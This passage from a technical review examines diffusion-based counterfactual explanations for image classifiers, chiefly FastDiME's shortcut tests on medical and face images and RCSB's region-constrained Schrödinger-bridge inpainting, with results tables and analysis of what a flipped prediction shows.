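| Pneumothorax, chest drain | 100% | 0.98 | 0.65 | 0.13 | 0.04 | 0.22 |
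| | 75% | 0.87 | 0.73 | 0.07 | 0.01 | 0.10 |
| | 50% | 0.70 | 0.71 | 0.03 | −0.01 | 0.02 |
| Malignancy, ruler markings | 100% | 0.98 | 0.70 | 0.19 | 0.15 | 0.20 |
| | 75% | 0.86 | 0.82 | 0.10 | 0.01 | 0.09 |
| | 50% | 0.87 | 0.85 | 0.09 | −0.04 | 0.03 |
| Age, smile | 100% | 0.98 | 0.65 | 0.32 | 0.36 | 0.27 |
| | 75% | 0.91 | 0.84 | 0.17 | 0.18 | 0.04 |
| | 50% | 0.87 | 0.87 | 0.14 | 0.09 | −0.04 |

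MAD rises with the bias of the training set in all four datasets, so the method ranks the classifiers correctly. It is less useful for judging a single classifier. For pacemakers, MAD is 0.15 with a 75% bias and 0.12 with none, so a user who measured 0.15 on a classifier with unknown training data could not tell whether that data was biased. The signed drop separates the two cases better, at 0.14 with the bias and −0.01 without it.

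### One X-ray from edit to conclusion

Given a chest X-ray from the balanced test set that shows both a pacemaker and an enlarged heart, FastDiME adds noise up to step 160 of a 400-step schedule and denoises the image towards "no pacemaker". From step 80 onwards, the mask limits the edit to the places where the estimate differs most from the original image, ideally the device, its leads and a margin around them. The counterfactual shows the same chest without the pacemaker.

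The classifier trained with the 100% bias scores both versions of the image. Suppose it gives the factual image a 0.90 probability of cardiomegaly. With the average drop of 0.40, the counterfactual gets 0.50, although the heart is as large as before. If the edit changed only the pacemaker, the classifier was treating the device as evidence of disease.

The edit may also have altered the heart, because a diffusion model trained on hospital images can learn to associate pacemakers with enlarged hearts. Weng and colleagues reduced this risk by training the shortcut classifier only on patients with the disease, so that it could not use signs of the disease to detect the pacemaker. The balanced classifier's confidence in cardiomegaly hardly changes on average when the pacemaker is removed, and its AUROC is 0.73 on the factual images and 0.74 on the edited ones, so the edits evidently left the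 signs of disease in place. A hospital testing a finished product would not normally have a balanced classifier for this check.

### When the shortcut is only partly removed

The weakest result in the table is for chest drains. With the 100% bias, the pneumothorax classifier's AUROC falls from 0.98 to 0.65 once the drains stop predicting the disease, so it clearly relied on them. But removing the drains lowers its confidence by only 0.04.

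The most likely reason is that FastDiME often failed to remove them. In a separate test on images that all contained the shortcut, Weng and colleagues measured how much the edit changed the shortcut classifier's confidence. The average change was 0.76 for pacemakers but only 0.37 for ruler markings and 0.22 for drains. The diagnostic classifiers' drops follow the same order, at 0.40, 0.15 and 0.04. For drains, DiME changed the shortcut classifier's confidence only slightly more (0.25), so the mask is not the main obstacle there. For rulers, DiME's change was 0.52, so FastDiME's restrictions may have hindered removal more.

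A small drop after removal can therefore mean either that the classifier ignores the shortcut or that the shortcut is still in the image. At the 75% bias, removing drains or rulers lowered confidence by only 0.01, so a user who tested only removal would have concluded that neither classifier relied on the shortcut. Adding the shortcut raised their confidence by 0.10 and 0.09, so it is worth testing both directions and checking the shortcut classifier's response first.

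Weng and colleagues attribute most failed edits to the guiding classifier. Its prediction can flip before the feature visibly changes, and the guidance then fades. They suggest using a classifier trained to resist adversarial attacks. This is reasonable for shortcut tests, where the guiding classifier is only a tool, but it doesn't help when that classifier is the one being explained.

### How local the shortcuts are

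The mask is based on the premise that shortcuts "tend to be highly localized", which Weng and colleagues state but do not measure. The premise fits pacemakers best, because the device is compact, although its leads extend towards the heart. Drains and ruler markings have clear boundaries but can be long. A thin line across a 224-pixel image takes up 9% of the picture once it is widened to the 21 pixels used for the medical masks. Smiles fit the premise only partly, because ACE's smile edits also raised the cheekbones and reddened the cheeks.

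The paper opens with the example of classifiers that recognise sheep by the grass around them. This example doesn't fit a method that confines edits to one region, because grass can fill most of a photograph. None of the four experiments includes such a background, or a shortcut in the colour or texture of the whole image, so they give no evidence about how the mask would handle one.

FastDiME also needs a shortcut that somebody already suspects and has labelled. Weng and colleagues annotated the pacemakers and rulers themselves. For drains, they trained a network on 3,543 annotated X-rays and used its most confident predictions to label more. Once the shortcut classifier exists, new test images need no diagnostic labels, so the check is easy to repeat. But it can only measure reliance on a named feature, whereas an ordinary counterfactual, guided by the classifier under suspicion, might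 expose a feature that nobody thought of.

### Failure on ImageNet

Guo and colleagues list ImageNet results for FastDiME as an ordinary explanation method, taken from Sobieski and colleagues' experiments. FastDiME flipped the classifier's prediction on 14% of images for sorrel and zebra, 18% for cougar and cheetah, and 20% for Persian and Egyptian cat. Guo and colleagues describe the flip rate as close to zero, which is accurate for DiME but somewhat understates FastDiME's results.

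FastDiME evidently changed the images a great deal without moving them to the target class, since S3, the similarity to the factual image, was only 0.10 to 0.22. An overly tight mask is therefore an implausible cause of the failure, because it would have kept the images close to their originals. ACE's $\ell_1$ version also failed on many images of sorrels and zebras, but its S3 there was 0.92.

The one-step estimate cannot be the whole explanation either, because MaskDiME uses the same estimate and flips at least 99.7% of images for every pair. MaskDiME multiplies the guidance gradient by 6.5 on ImageNet and derives its masks from the classifier's gradients, so FastDiME's guidance may have been too weak or poorly directed. While developing their own method on ImageNet, Sobieski and colleagues found that the size of the classifier's gradient fluctuated strongly from step to step, even with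 clean-image estimates. Smoothing the gradient improved their results, but FastDiME doesn't do this. FastDiME's settings for faces come from DiME, and better tuning for ImageNet might have raised the flip rates.

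## RCSB, which fills a fixed region under classifier guidance

ACE and FastDiME compute their masks from the edit, so users can't test the effect of changing only a bird's head. RCSB, the Region-Constrained Counterfactual Schrödinger Bridge by Sobieski and colleagues, takes the mask as an input. The mask can come from a user's brush, a segmentation model or an attribution map, and the sampler works the same way for each. The goal is to sample an image that the classifier assigns to the target class and that is identical to the factual image outside the region.

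RCSB also uses a different kind of generator, a network trained to fill holes in photographs. ACE and FastDiME adapt ordinary diffusion models, which are trained to make whole images from noise. RCSB flips at least 94.7% of predictions on the three ImageNet pairs where DiME and FastDiME mostly fail.

### A bridge from masked images to complete ones

Starting from pure noise is wasteful for inpainting, because most of the picture is already known. Liu, Vahdat and colleagues (2023), in *I2SB*, trained a network to start from the damaged image instead. The title stands for "image-to-image Schrödinger bridge" and refers to a problem that the physicist Erwin Schrödinger posed in the early 1930s. Take a simple random process $P$, such as plain diffusion, and two distributions, $p_A$ and $p_B$. Among all random processes $Q$ that have $p_A$ at one end and $p_B$ at the other, find the one that differs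 least from $P$:

$$\min_{Q \in \Pi(p_A,\, p_B)} D_{\mathrm{KL}}(Q \,\Vert\, P)$$

The Kullback–Leibler divergence $D_{\mathrm{KL}}$ measures how much two probability distributions differ, here distributions over whole paths. For inpainting, $p_A$ is the distribution of complete images and $p_B$ is the distribution of masked ones. If $p_B$ is pure noise, the bridge reduces to an ordinary diffusion model.

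Solving this problem in general takes a lot of computation. On 256-pixel images, an earlier solver was six times slower than a diffusion model and needed three times the memory. Liu and colleagues avoid the general problem by training on pairs, each consisting of a complete image $x_0$ and its masked version $x_1$. Such pairs cost almost nothing, since anyone can cut a hole in a photograph. For a single pair, a formula gives the intermediate image at any time $t$ between 0 and 1. If the process adds noise at a constant rate $\beta$, the formula is

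$$x_t = x_0 + t\,(x_1 - x_0) + \sqrt{\beta\, t(1-t)}\;\epsilon, \qquad \epsilon \sim \mathcal{N}(0, I)$$

The first two terms interpolate between the complete image and the masked one. The added noise is strongest halfway and zero at both ends.

In each training step, the program picks a photograph, a mask and a time, and computes $x_t$ from the formula. The network $\epsilon_\theta$ receives $x_t$ and $t$ and learns to predict $(x_t - x_0)/\sigma_t$, where $\sigma_t^2$ is the noise variance accumulated between time 0 and $t$. The loss counts only the pixels inside the hole. Once trained, the network gives a clean-image estimate in one pass:

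$$\hat{x}_0 = x_t - \sigma_t\, \epsilon_\theta(x_t, t)$$

Liu and colleagues initialised the network with the weights of an existing ImageNet diffusion model, so it has the same architecture and size.

RCSB fills the hole in $x_1$ with Gaussian noise, so inside the region the bridge still starts from noise. In the version of the bridge that RCSB uses, the known pixels stay clean throughout, whereas RePaint's intermediate images are noisy all over. RCSB's intermediate images are therefore closer to real photographs, and the classifier can use the intact context even when the infill is still rough.

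This version lets $\beta$ go to zero, which removes the noise term and leaves only the crossfade:

$$x_t = x_0 + t\,(x_1 - x_0)$$

After that, the only randomness is in the noise that fills the hole at the start, and the results are much worse without it. When Liu and colleagues left the hole blank, the deterministic version's FID was 50.9 points worse than the random version's for a square hole in the centre and 13.0 points worse for irregular holes covering 20–30% of the image. With noise in the hole, the deterministic version was 0.1 points better in both cases. A blank hole has many plausible infills, but a deterministic process can return only one, which is probably close to their average.

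Without a classifier, the bridge inpainted better than Palette, a diffusion model that receives the masked image as an extra input but starts from noise. For irregular holes covering 20–30% of the image, FID was 3.2 for the bridge and 4.1 for Liu and colleagues' reimplementation of Palette. The bridge came close to its best quality after 2 to 10 passes through the network, while Palette needed at least 100 for similar quality.

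Sobieski and colleagues also chose this network because it was trained on ImageNet, like the classifiers they wanted to explain. Stable Diffusion, a popular image generator, was trained on about five billion images, while ImageNet has about one million. A generator with a much larger training set can add realistic features that are absent from the classifier's training data, and the classifier's response to them may be weak evidence of how it treats ordinary photographs.

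### The algorithm, line by line

RCSB needs a factual image $x^*$, a mask $M$, a target class $y$, the bridge network and the classifier $f$. The user also sets the number of steps $N$ (100 by default), a guidance scale $s$ and a starting time $\tau$. The image at step $n$ is $z_n$, and $n$ counts down from $N$ to 0.

1. Fill the region with noise: $x_1 = (1-M)\odot x^* + M \odot z$, with $z \sim \mathcal{N}(0, I)$.
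2. Divide the time from $\tau$ down to 0 into $N$ steps.
3. Make the starting image by interpolation: $z_N = x^* + \tau\,(x_1 - x^*)$.
4. At each step, run the bridge network on $z_n$ to get the clean-image estimate $\hat{x}_0$.
5. Run the classifier on the estimate and compute the gradient $g_n = \nabla_{z_n} \log f(y \mid \hat{x}_0)$.
6. Smooth the gradient with the Adam rule to get $\bar{g}_n$.
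7. At the first step only, record the length of the smoothed gradient, $\ell = \lVert \bar{g}_N \rVert$.
8. Push the image towards the target class: $\bar{z}_n = z_n + s\,\bar{g}_n / \ell$.
9. Move part of the way towards the estimate: $z_{n-1} = w_n\,\hat{x}_0 + (1-w_n)\,\bar{z}_n$.

After the last step, $z_0$ is the counterfactual, provided that the classifier's prediction has flipped.

With $\tau = 0.6$, the region starts as a mixture of 40% original content and 60% noise, while the rest of the image is the original photograph. Unlike FastDiME, RCSB computes the gradient in line 5 by backpropagating through the bridge network as well as the classifier, so every step includes one forward and one backward pass through both.

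The weight $w_n$ in line 9 depends on how much noise variance the bridge assigns to each step. If the noise rate is constant and all steps are equally long, the weight is $1/n$. The first of 100 steps then moves the image a hundredth of the way to the current estimate, the step at $n = 2$ moves it halfway, and the last step moves it all the way. (Liu and colleagues' schedule is not constant, so the actual weights differ.) The finished image is therefore the network's last estimate, and the classifier's pushes affect it only by changing the images the network receives as input.

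Applying Bayes' theorem exactly would also multiply each push by a factor that varies from step to step. Sobieski and colleagues dropped this factor because the results were more meaningful without it, and because they wanted weaker guidance at the end to avoid adversarial changes.

Unlike DiME, RCSB has no term that penalises distance from the factual image. It relies on the mask and the starting time to limit that distance, so the only outside signal in the guidance is the gradient of the classifier under study.

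### What keeps the other pixels fixed

Sobieski and colleagues write that the content outside the region stays unchanged in the final image, but no line of their published algorithm guarantees this. The starting image is correct there, because $x_1$ and $x^*$ are identical outside the region. Line 8 then adds the classifier's gradient everywhere, and that gradient is generally nonzero across the whole image because the classifier processes the whole estimate.

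Liu and colleagues' inpainting set-up could solve this, because their network predicts only the masked region during generation and the remaining pixels come from the input. If RCSB's implementation does the same and takes those pixels from the factual image, the last estimate, and therefore the counterfactual, matches the factual image exactly outside the region. If it took them from the pushed image $\bar{z}_n$ or from $z_n$, traces of the earlier pushes would remain there.

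Anyone implementing RCSB from the published algorithm should therefore multiply the gradient by the mask, or paste the original pixels back after each step as RePaint does. They can check a finished counterfactual by subtracting the factual image from it, which should give zero everywhere outside the region.

### From naive guidance to the final version

Sobieski and colleagues developed this procedure in stages and evaluated each stage on about 2,000 ImageNet photographs of zebras and sorrels. In their illustrated example, a zebra has to become a sorrel and the region covers the entire animal, which is difficult because the infill has to contain a whole horse.

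The naive version computes the classifier's gradient directly from the intermediate image, where the region is still full of noise. In the example, the infill was unrealistic and looked little like the target class. FID was 46.4.

Replacing the intermediate image with the clean-image estimate lowered FID to 27.5, by far the largest improvement of the four. A shape resembling a sorrel appeared, with missing parts and visible artefacts. This agrees with DiME's experiments on faces, where gradients from clean images also worked much better than gradients from noisy ones.

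The next change addressed the size of the gradient, which still fluctuated strongly from one step to the next. Adam, a rule that programmers normally use to train neural networks, evens out such fluctuations by keeping two running averages for every colour value of every pixel, one of the gradient and one of its square. With the standard settings,

$$m_n = 0.9\,m_{n+1} + 0.1\,g_n, \qquad v_n = 0.999\,v_{n+1} + 0.001\,g_n^2, \qquad \bar{g}_n \propto \frac{\hat{m}_n}{\sqrt{\hat{v}_n}}$$

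where the hats mark a correction for the fact that both averages start at zero. The division removes most of the gradient's size and keeps its direction, and the averaging damps changes of direction that last for only one step. With Adam, the missing parts of the sorrel appeared, and FID fell to 23.1.

Adam made the guidance too strong, however. The usual guidance scale of 1 produced extreme artefacts, so Sobieski and colleagues had to lower it to about 0.01. Dividing every gradient by the length of the first one worked better than any of the schedules they tried for varying the scale during sampling. It lowered FID to 20.2, reduced artefacts and improved colour balance.

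The paper calls this adaptive normalization, but the published algorithm probably adapts very little. At the first step, Adam has only one gradient to average, so its division leaves little more than the gradient's sign. Every colour value then gets a push of nearly the same size, much as in ACE's attack, so the first smoothed gradient has nearly the same length for every image. Dividing by that length amounts to choosing another fixed guidance scale. The paper's text instead describes recording the length of the classifier's own gradient, which varies between images, so the implementation may differ from the published algorithm.

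The last change was to start part-way through the diffusion process, with $\tau$ below 1. At $\tau = 1$, the region starts as pure noise, and RCSB has to generate the animal's outline and pose from scratch. A lower $\tau$ leaves some of the original image in the region, so the new animal can keep the original's pose. FID fell to 16.1, and the edits became subtler. The starting time for this test is 0.4 in the paper's main text and 0.6 in its appendix.

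These figures measure realism, not whether the prediction flipped. An infill unaffected by the classifier could have a good FID, and the part-way start lowers FID partly by preserving more of the original photograph. The measured effect of each change also depends on the order in which Sobieski and colleagues added them. The evidence is best for the clean-image estimate, because its effect is large and the example gained features of the target class at the same stage.

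The exact starting time seems to matter little once it is well below 1. With a region of 10% and a guidance scale of 3, FID was 10.1 for $\tau = 0.2$ and 10.8 for $\tau = 0.4$. Although $\tau = 0.2$ keeps more of the original, it also flipped slightly more predictions (95.8% against 94.3%). The guidance scale has a clearer effect. With a region of 15% and $\tau = 0.4$, doubling it from 2 to 4 raised the flip rate from 97.7% to 99.6% and FID from 11.2 to 15.3.

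### Results on ImageNet

For the main comparison, Sobieski and colleagues explained a ResNet50 image classifier on three pairs of similar animals. They took every ImageNet training image of these animals that the classifier labels correctly, about 2,000 per pair, and tried to change each one into the other class in its pair. Because the edits run in both directions, the edited set still contains both animals, so FID does not penalise the change of class itself.

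The table lists RCSB with regions of 10% and 30% of the image, both computed from attribution maps, and with $\tau = 0.6$. The guidance scale is 3 for the smaller region and 1.5 for the larger one. DVCE, which Augustin and colleagues introduced in 2022, is an unmasked diffusion method that corrects the classifier's gradient with that of a second classifier trained to resist adversarial attacks. LDCE-cls is one version of *Latent Diffusion Counterfactual Explanations*. Lower values are better for FID and sFID, and higher values for the other columns.

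| Pair | Method | Flip rate (%) | FID | sFID | COUT | S3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zebra, sorrel | ACE $\ell_2$ | 81.0 | 67.7 | 98.4 | −0.25 | 0.90 |
| | DVCE | 57.8 | 33.1 | 43.9 | −0.21 | 0.62 |
| | LDCE-cls | 88.0 | 84.2 | 107.2 | −0.06 | 0.78 |
| | RCSB, 10% | 94.7 | 8.0 | 16.2 | 0.74 | 0.88 |
| | RCSB, 30% | 99.7 | 13.0 | 20.4 | 0.70 | 0.82 |
| Cheetah, cougar | ACE $\ell_2$ | 95.0 | 74.1 | 102.5 | 0.12 | 0.88 |
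| | DVCE | 99.0 | 46.9 | 54.1 | 0.49 | 0.70 |
| | LDCE-cls | 100.0 | 71.0 | 91.8 | 0.51 | 0.62 |
| | RCSB, 10% | 100.0 | 17.2 | 26.6 | 0.92 | 0.92 |
| | RCSB, 30% | 100.0 | 30.2 | 39.2 | 0.79 | 0.87 |
| Egyptian cat, Persian cat | ACE $\ell_2$ | 97.0 | 107.3 | 160.4 | 0.34 | 0.78 |
| | DVCE | 98.5 | 46.6 | 59.2 | 0.60 | 0.59 |
| | LDCE-cls | 99.0 | 102.7 | 140.7 | 0.52 | 0.63 |
| | RCSB, 10% | 100.0 | 23.0 | 40.0 | 0.92 | 0.87 |
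| | RCSB, 30% | 100.0 | 41.1 | 56.3 | 0.82 | 0.79 |

The flip rates for zebra and sorrel are the most impressive result, because every other method fails on many of these images. RCSB also has the best realism scores for every pair, but its lead depends on the size of the region. For the cats, its FID is half of DVCE's when the region covers 10% of the image, but only 12% lower when it covers 30%. Part of the lead on FID comes from the copied pixels, and part of the high COUT comes from the small mask.

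The comparison has some weaknesses. The figures for ACE and LDCE come from the LDCE paper, while Sobieski and colleagues ran DVCE themselves because they could not fully reproduce its original evaluation. They tuned DVCE on a subset of the zebra and sorrel images, but it still flipped only 57.8% of the images for that pair of classes. The test photographs come from ImageNet's training set. Liu and colleagues tested their bridge on the validation set, so they presumably trained it on the photographs that RCSB later edited. The network may produce a more realistic infill for a picture it was trained on, though diffusion models trained on ImageNet would share this advantage.

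All three pairs differ mainly in colour and coat pattern, so Sobieski and colleagues added three tests that require changing an object's shape, with a region covering 10% of the image. RCSB flipped 97.2% of pretzels to bagels (77.4% for DVCE), 97.8% of hatchets to hammers (92.8%) and 98.9% of paperknives to wooden spoons (88.2%). Its FID was about a third of DVCE's in each test.

The same settings worked for most other classifiers on the zebra and sorrel images. The flip rate was 98.0% for the older VGG16 network and 98.9% for the vision transformer ViT-B/16. For a ResNet50 trained to resist adversarial attacks, the flip rate was only 36.2% and the FID was 47.5. Sobieski and colleagues expect tuning to improve this result but did not test this.

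Repeated runs on one image differ only because the region starts from different noise. For zebra and sorrel, the average perceptual distance between two runs was 0.067 when the region covered 10% of the image and 0.129 when it covered 30%. A user who wants several different explanations of one prediction therefore needs a larger region or several regions.

RCSB's lead is smaller on faces, where the older methods already work well. On CelebA it flipped 99.8% of smiles, but its FID of 2.98 was worse than the 1.27 of ACE's $\ell_1$ version. On CelebA-HQ, RCSB had the better FID for age (4.92 against 5.31) but the worse sFID (27.3 against 21.7), so which method's edits look more realistic depends on the measure.

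### How much the bridge contributes

RCSB combines a mask, a guidance procedure and a bridge, and the main table doesn't separate their effects. To isolate the bridge's effect, Sobieski and colleagues combined their guidance and automatically chosen regions with three inpainting methods that use ordinary diffusion models. The first was RePaint, by Lugmayr and colleagues. The second, MCG (Manifold Constrained Gradient), corrects each denoising step with the gradient of the mismatch with the known pixels and then restores those pixels. The third, DDRM (Denoising Diffusion Restoration Models), builds the known pixels into each step through a decomposition of the masking operation.

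Each method had 24 hours on an A100 graphics card per pair of animals, so the slower ones processed fewer images. The table shows the number of images, the generator forward passes per explanation, the FID for each pair and the range of flip rates. RCSB's figures cover its three main settings, with regions of 10%, 20% and 30%.

| Inpainter | Images per pair | Forward passes | FID, zebra and sorrel | FID, cheetah and cougar | FID, cats | Flip rate (%) |
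|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| RePaint | about 400 | 2,410 | 63.8 | 129.3 | 148.7 | 99.0–99.5 |
| MCG | about 800 | 1,000 | 43.2 | 76.6 | 93.7 | 96.0–100.0 |
| DDRM | about 2,000 | 200 | 42.5 | 60.5 | 59.2 | 99.6–100.0 |
| Bridge (RCSB) | about 2,000 | 100 | 8.0–13.0 | 17.2–30.2 | 23.0–41.1 | 94.7–100.0 |

All three replacements for the bridge flip nearly every prediction, so the bridge is not necessary for high flip rates, which evidently come from the guidance and the choice of region. The bridge does make the images more realistic. DDRM is the fairest comparison because it has about as many images as RCSB, and its FID is 1.4 to 3.3 times as high as that of RCSB with the largest region. The FIDs of RePaint and MCG are hard to interpret because their samples are smaller.

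Some of this gap might come from the part-way start. The description of the three adaptations mentions the smoothed and normalised gradient but no part-way start, so the replacement generators may have filled the region from pure noise. In the earlier stage-by-stage test, however, RCSB without the part-way start and with a region of 30% had an FID of 20.2 for zebra and sorrel, still less than half of DDRM's 42.5. The bridge was also trained specifically on masked images, an advantage none of the other generators had.

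RCSB also needs the fewest network evaluations of the methods that Sobieski and colleagues counted. Each explanation takes 100 forward and 100 backward passes through the generator, and the same number through the classifier. LDCE needs 191 of each. DVCE needs 200 of each through the generator, but it runs both of its classifiers 1,600 times in each direction because it feeds them 16 altered copies of the image at every step. ACE needs 520 forward and 500 backward passes through the generator. Sobieski and colleagues estimate that a backward pass takes twice as much computation as a forward one, in which case ACE's generator passes would take about five times as much computation as RCSB's.

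This count leaves out training. ACE and FastDiME can use any existing diffusion model for the type of image, but RCSB needs a bridge trained for inpainting. Liu and colleagues had published one for ImageNet. Sobieski and colleagues had to train their own for faces, starting from existing diffusion models, with 40,000 iterations for CelebA-HQ and 100,000 for CelebA. Training a bridge would outweigh the savings in sampling for somebody who wants to explain only a few predictions on a new dataset.

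### How large the region can be

The ImageNet bridge was trained to fill irregular holes that cover 20–30% of the image. It also handles smaller regions without difficulty, and its infills remain good up to about 40–45% of the image, then deteriorate. Sobieski and colleagues used this one network for all their ImageNet experiments, although Liu and colleagues had also trained one on holes of 10–20%.

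Because of this limit, one RCSB experiment that used a segmentation model to outline the whole animal left out every image in which the outline covered more than 40% of the picture. That excludes close-ups, in which the animal fills most of the frame. A user with such a photograph has to choose a part of the animal, and the explanation then shows only how changes to that part could alter the classifier's decision.

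The theory sets no upper bound on the region's size, and somebody could train a bridge on larger regions. Sobieski and colleagues leave open whether it would work well for a region covering, for example, 90% of the image. The bridge's main advantage over a diffusion model is the clean surroundings, which shrink as the region grows. At 100%, the masked image would be pure noise and the advantage would be gone. The published ImageNet version therefore can't serve as its own unmasked control, so every comparison between RCSB and an unmasked method also compares two different generators.

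## What a flipped prediction says about the chosen region

RCSB lets users choose the region it edits, and Sobieski and colleagues argue that this makes it a tool for finding causes. In their introduction they write that users can "infer causally about the model's change in prediction", and a later heading refers to causal inference about "the model's reasoning". The change in prediction is the difference between the classifier's outputs for two images, whereas the reasoning is whatever made the classifier label the original photograph a jay. The experiments support the claim about changes well but give much weaker evidence about reasoning.

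### Where the regions come from

By default, RCSB takes its region from an attribution map, a heatmap that scores each pixel's contribution to the prediction. The method behind the map is Integrated Gradients, which turns a blank image gradually into the photograph and averages the classifier's gradient along the way. With $x$ the photograph, $x'$ the blank image and $f_c$ the output for the predicted class, the attribution of pixel $i$ is

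$$a_i = (x_i - x'_i)\int_0^1 \frac{\partial f_c\left(x' + \alpha(x-x')\right)}{\partial x_i}\, d\alpha$$

For a photograph of a squirrel, the highest attributions lay around the head. But when Sobieski and colleagues kept the top 5% of pixels, they got a region of specks spread over the picture. They therefore divide the image into square cells, give each cell the sum of the absolute attributions inside it, and keep the highest-scoring cells until these cover the chosen share of the image:

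$$A_k = \sum_{i \,\in\, \text{cell } k} |a_i|$$

A 256 × 256 pixel image divided into cells 16 pixels wide has 256 cells. The region is five percent of these, which is about 13 cells, or 3,328 of the 65,536 pixels. For the squirrel, those cells covered only the head.

Because the sum uses absolute values, a pixel that counts against "squirrel" adds as much to its cell as one that counts for it. The main benchmark used 4-pixel cells, so a 10% region consisted of about 410 of the 4,096 cells, which could lie anywhere in the picture and may be hard to describe as a part of the animal. Larger cells would probably have worked as well, since 16-pixel cells flipped the prediction for about as many zebra and sorrel images, with slightly different settings.

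Sobieski and colleagues compared 11 attribution methods on the zebra and sorrel photographs, using a region covering 20% of the image and 4-pixel cells. They chose Integrated Gradients for its balance across the scores.

| Attribution method | Flip rate (%) | COUT | FID |
|---|---|---|---|
| Saliency | 98.4 | 0.75 | 15.2 |
| DeepLift | 97.9 | 0.73 | 9.2 |
| Input × Gradient | 97.8 | 0.73 | 9.0 |
| Integrated Gradients | 97.4 | 0.72 | 9.5 |
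| GradientShap | 97.4 | 0.74 | 10.5 |
| Guided Backpropagation | 96.5 | 0.72 | 13.8 |
| Guided GradCAM | 96.1 | 0.71 | 15.1 |
| Layer-wise Relevance Propagation | 93.6 | 0.62 | 7.5 |
| LIME | 88.4 | 0.55 | 12.9 |
| GradCAM | 87.1 | 0.52 | 14.1 |
| Occlusion | 86.0 | 0.50 | 13.9 |

The eight methods with flip rates above 90% trace the prediction back through the network to individual pixels. Saliency, which has the highest rate, is simply the classifier's gradient. LIME, GradCAM and Occlusion are coarser. LIME and Occlusion cover parts of the image and measure how the prediction responds, while GradCAM makes a low-resolution map from a late layer of the network.

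RCSB steers the infill with the classifier's gradient, so it probably flips the prediction most often where that gradient is large. If so, a high flip rate shows that the classifier is sensitive to changes in a region, but not that the region held the evidence for the original class. The pixel-level maps may also produce more scattered regions, which would let the sampler change more parts of the animal.

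All 11 methods choose the region by analysing the classifier. To get regions that depend only on the picture's content, Sobieski and colleagues used Language Segment Anything, which finds and outlines the object named in a text prompt. With prompts such as "zebra" and "cat", the region was the whole animal.

Sobieski and colleagues also paired photographs at random with irregular "freeform" masks from the bridge's training data. These masks stand in for regions that a user might draw, and they may miss many of the pixels that matter most to the classifier. They built an interface that lets users draw their own regions with a brush, but they report those results only as example pictures, without flip rates.

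### How often each kind of region flips the prediction

In a further test, Sobieski and colleagues set the highest attributions to zero before summing the cells, which moves the region away from the most influential pixels. The table includes their run with the attributions of the top 60% of pixels set to zero. The starting time was 0.4 for the segmented animals and 0.6 for all other regions.

| Source of region | Area (%) | Guidance scale | Zebra, sorrel | Cheetah, cougar | Egyptian cat, Persian cat |
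|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Attribution map | 10 | 3 | 94.7 | 100.0 | 100.0 |
| Attribution map, top 60% set to zero | 10 | 3 | 77.7 | 93.4 | 93.1 |
| Attribution map | 20 | 1.5 | 97.4 | 99.9 | 100.0 |
| Random mask | 10–20 | 1.5 | 87.6 | 96.6 | 96.9 |
| Attribution map | 30 | 1.5 | 99.7 | 100.0 | 100.0 |
| Random mask | 20–30 | 1.5 | 92.2 | 99.6 | 99.3 |
| Segmented animal | up to 40 | 1.5 | 98.9 | 99.4 | 99.2 |

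Random masks flip predictions surprisingly often. At the same guidance scale, attribution regions covering 20% of the image had a flip rate about 10 percentage points higher than random masks covering 10–20% for zebras and sorrels, and about 3 points higher for the other pairs. Part of the difference may come from area, because the attribution regions always cover the full 20%. Regions from GradCAM and Occlusion also cover 20%, yet they flipped slightly fewer zebras and sorrels than the random masks.

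These rates limit how much a user can learn from one flip. Suppose a user thinks a region is equally likely to be as influential as an attribution region or no more influential than a random one. For zebras and sorrels, a flip raises the probability of the first possibility from 50% to 97.4 / (97.4 + 87.6), or 53%. A failure to flip lowers it to 2.6 / (2.6 + 12.4), or 17%. Failures are therefore far more informative than flips, but users will see few of them. For cheetahs and cougars, a flip raises the probability to 51%.

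In the example pictures, RCSB edits the animal where a random mask overlaps it and leaves background such as the sky mostly unchanged. This suggests that random masks work because the edited region is mostly a random piece of the animal, and many such pieces seem to be enough. The realism scores fit this explanation. FID for zebras and sorrels was 6.7 with the smaller random masks and 9.5 with attribution regions of 20%, and Sobieski and colleagues attribute the better score largely to parts of the random masks that the sampler left unchanged. For the segmented animals, FID rose to 32.8, partly because the edit had to change a whole animal and partly because fewer images qualified. Some of the random-mask flips may also be adversarial changes, which a flip rate cannot rule out.

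For the low-attribution regions, setting more attributions to zero lowered the flip rate for zebras and sorrels only until about half the pixels had been zeroed. The rate then stayed between 77% and 80%. Edits in the ordinary regions flipped 94.7% of the same kind of images, and edits in the low-attribution regions flipped 77.7%. If the two runs used the same photographs, at least 72% of them flipped with both regions. For the other two pairs, at least 93% did. So most of these photographs had more than one region where an edit could flip the prediction. The two regions can share some pixels, because a cell may contain both zeroed and remaining attributions.

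### What follows from a flip

Let $x^*$ be the factual image, $M$ the mask and $v$ the infill. If the pixels outside the region are exact copies, a successful edit establishes that

$$\arg\max_{y'} f\left(y' \mid M\odot v + (1-M)\odot x^*\right) = y$$

If the prediction flips, this change to the region is sufficient to make the classifier predict the target class when the rest of the image is held fixed. This conclusion needs no statistics, because the classifier always gives the same output for the same image. The change also meets one requirement of the stricter definition of a sufficient cause in *Explaining Image Classifiers* (2024), that the outcome be different under some other setting. The original pixels are such a setting, because the classifier predicted another class from them.

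The best argument for the region constraint is that it turns each edit into a controlled experiment in which only one part of the picture changes. In the first version of the paper, Sobieski and colleagues wrote that sound reasoning about a model requires limiting confounding factors as far as possible. An unconstrained edit has many. If one flips the prediction for the jay photograph, a viewer who expects the head to matter can easily attribute the flip to the head, even when changes to the branch or the caption helped cause it.

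Confining the edit to a region also prevents the generator from making mistakes elsewhere in the image. When Sobieski and colleagues used RCSB to turn a night snake into a kingsnake, they confined the edit to the animal because diffusion models often draw hands badly, and a distorted hand in the picture might have influenced the classifier. An unconstrained method would need a further test to rule out that influence.

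The region's original content may have contributed nothing to the original prediction, even if changing it flips the prediction. Kelly and Chockler (2025), in *Sufficient, Necessary and Complete Causal Explanations in Image Classification*, discuss contrastive explanations, a concept from logic that comes close to what a flip shows. A contrastive explanation is a smallest set of features that can change the prediction when given new values while all other features keep theirs. If changing a region flips the prediction, the region must contain such a set. But the definition requires only that some suitable values exist, and a sampler with classifier guidance searches for those values.

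In one of Sobieski and colleagues' examples, a classifier labels a photograph of a volcano and a seashore "volcano". RCSB edits only the shore, making the water a lighter blue and adding shapes like stones, and the prediction changes to "seashore", even though the volcano's pixels stay the same. Suppose the mountain gives "volcano" a score of 5 and the shore gives "seashore" a score of 4. Raising the "seashore" score to 6 flips the prediction without changing the evidence for "volcano". The edit shows what the classifier accepts as a seashore, as Sobieski and colleagues say, but it doesn't show that the first prediction was based on the shore.

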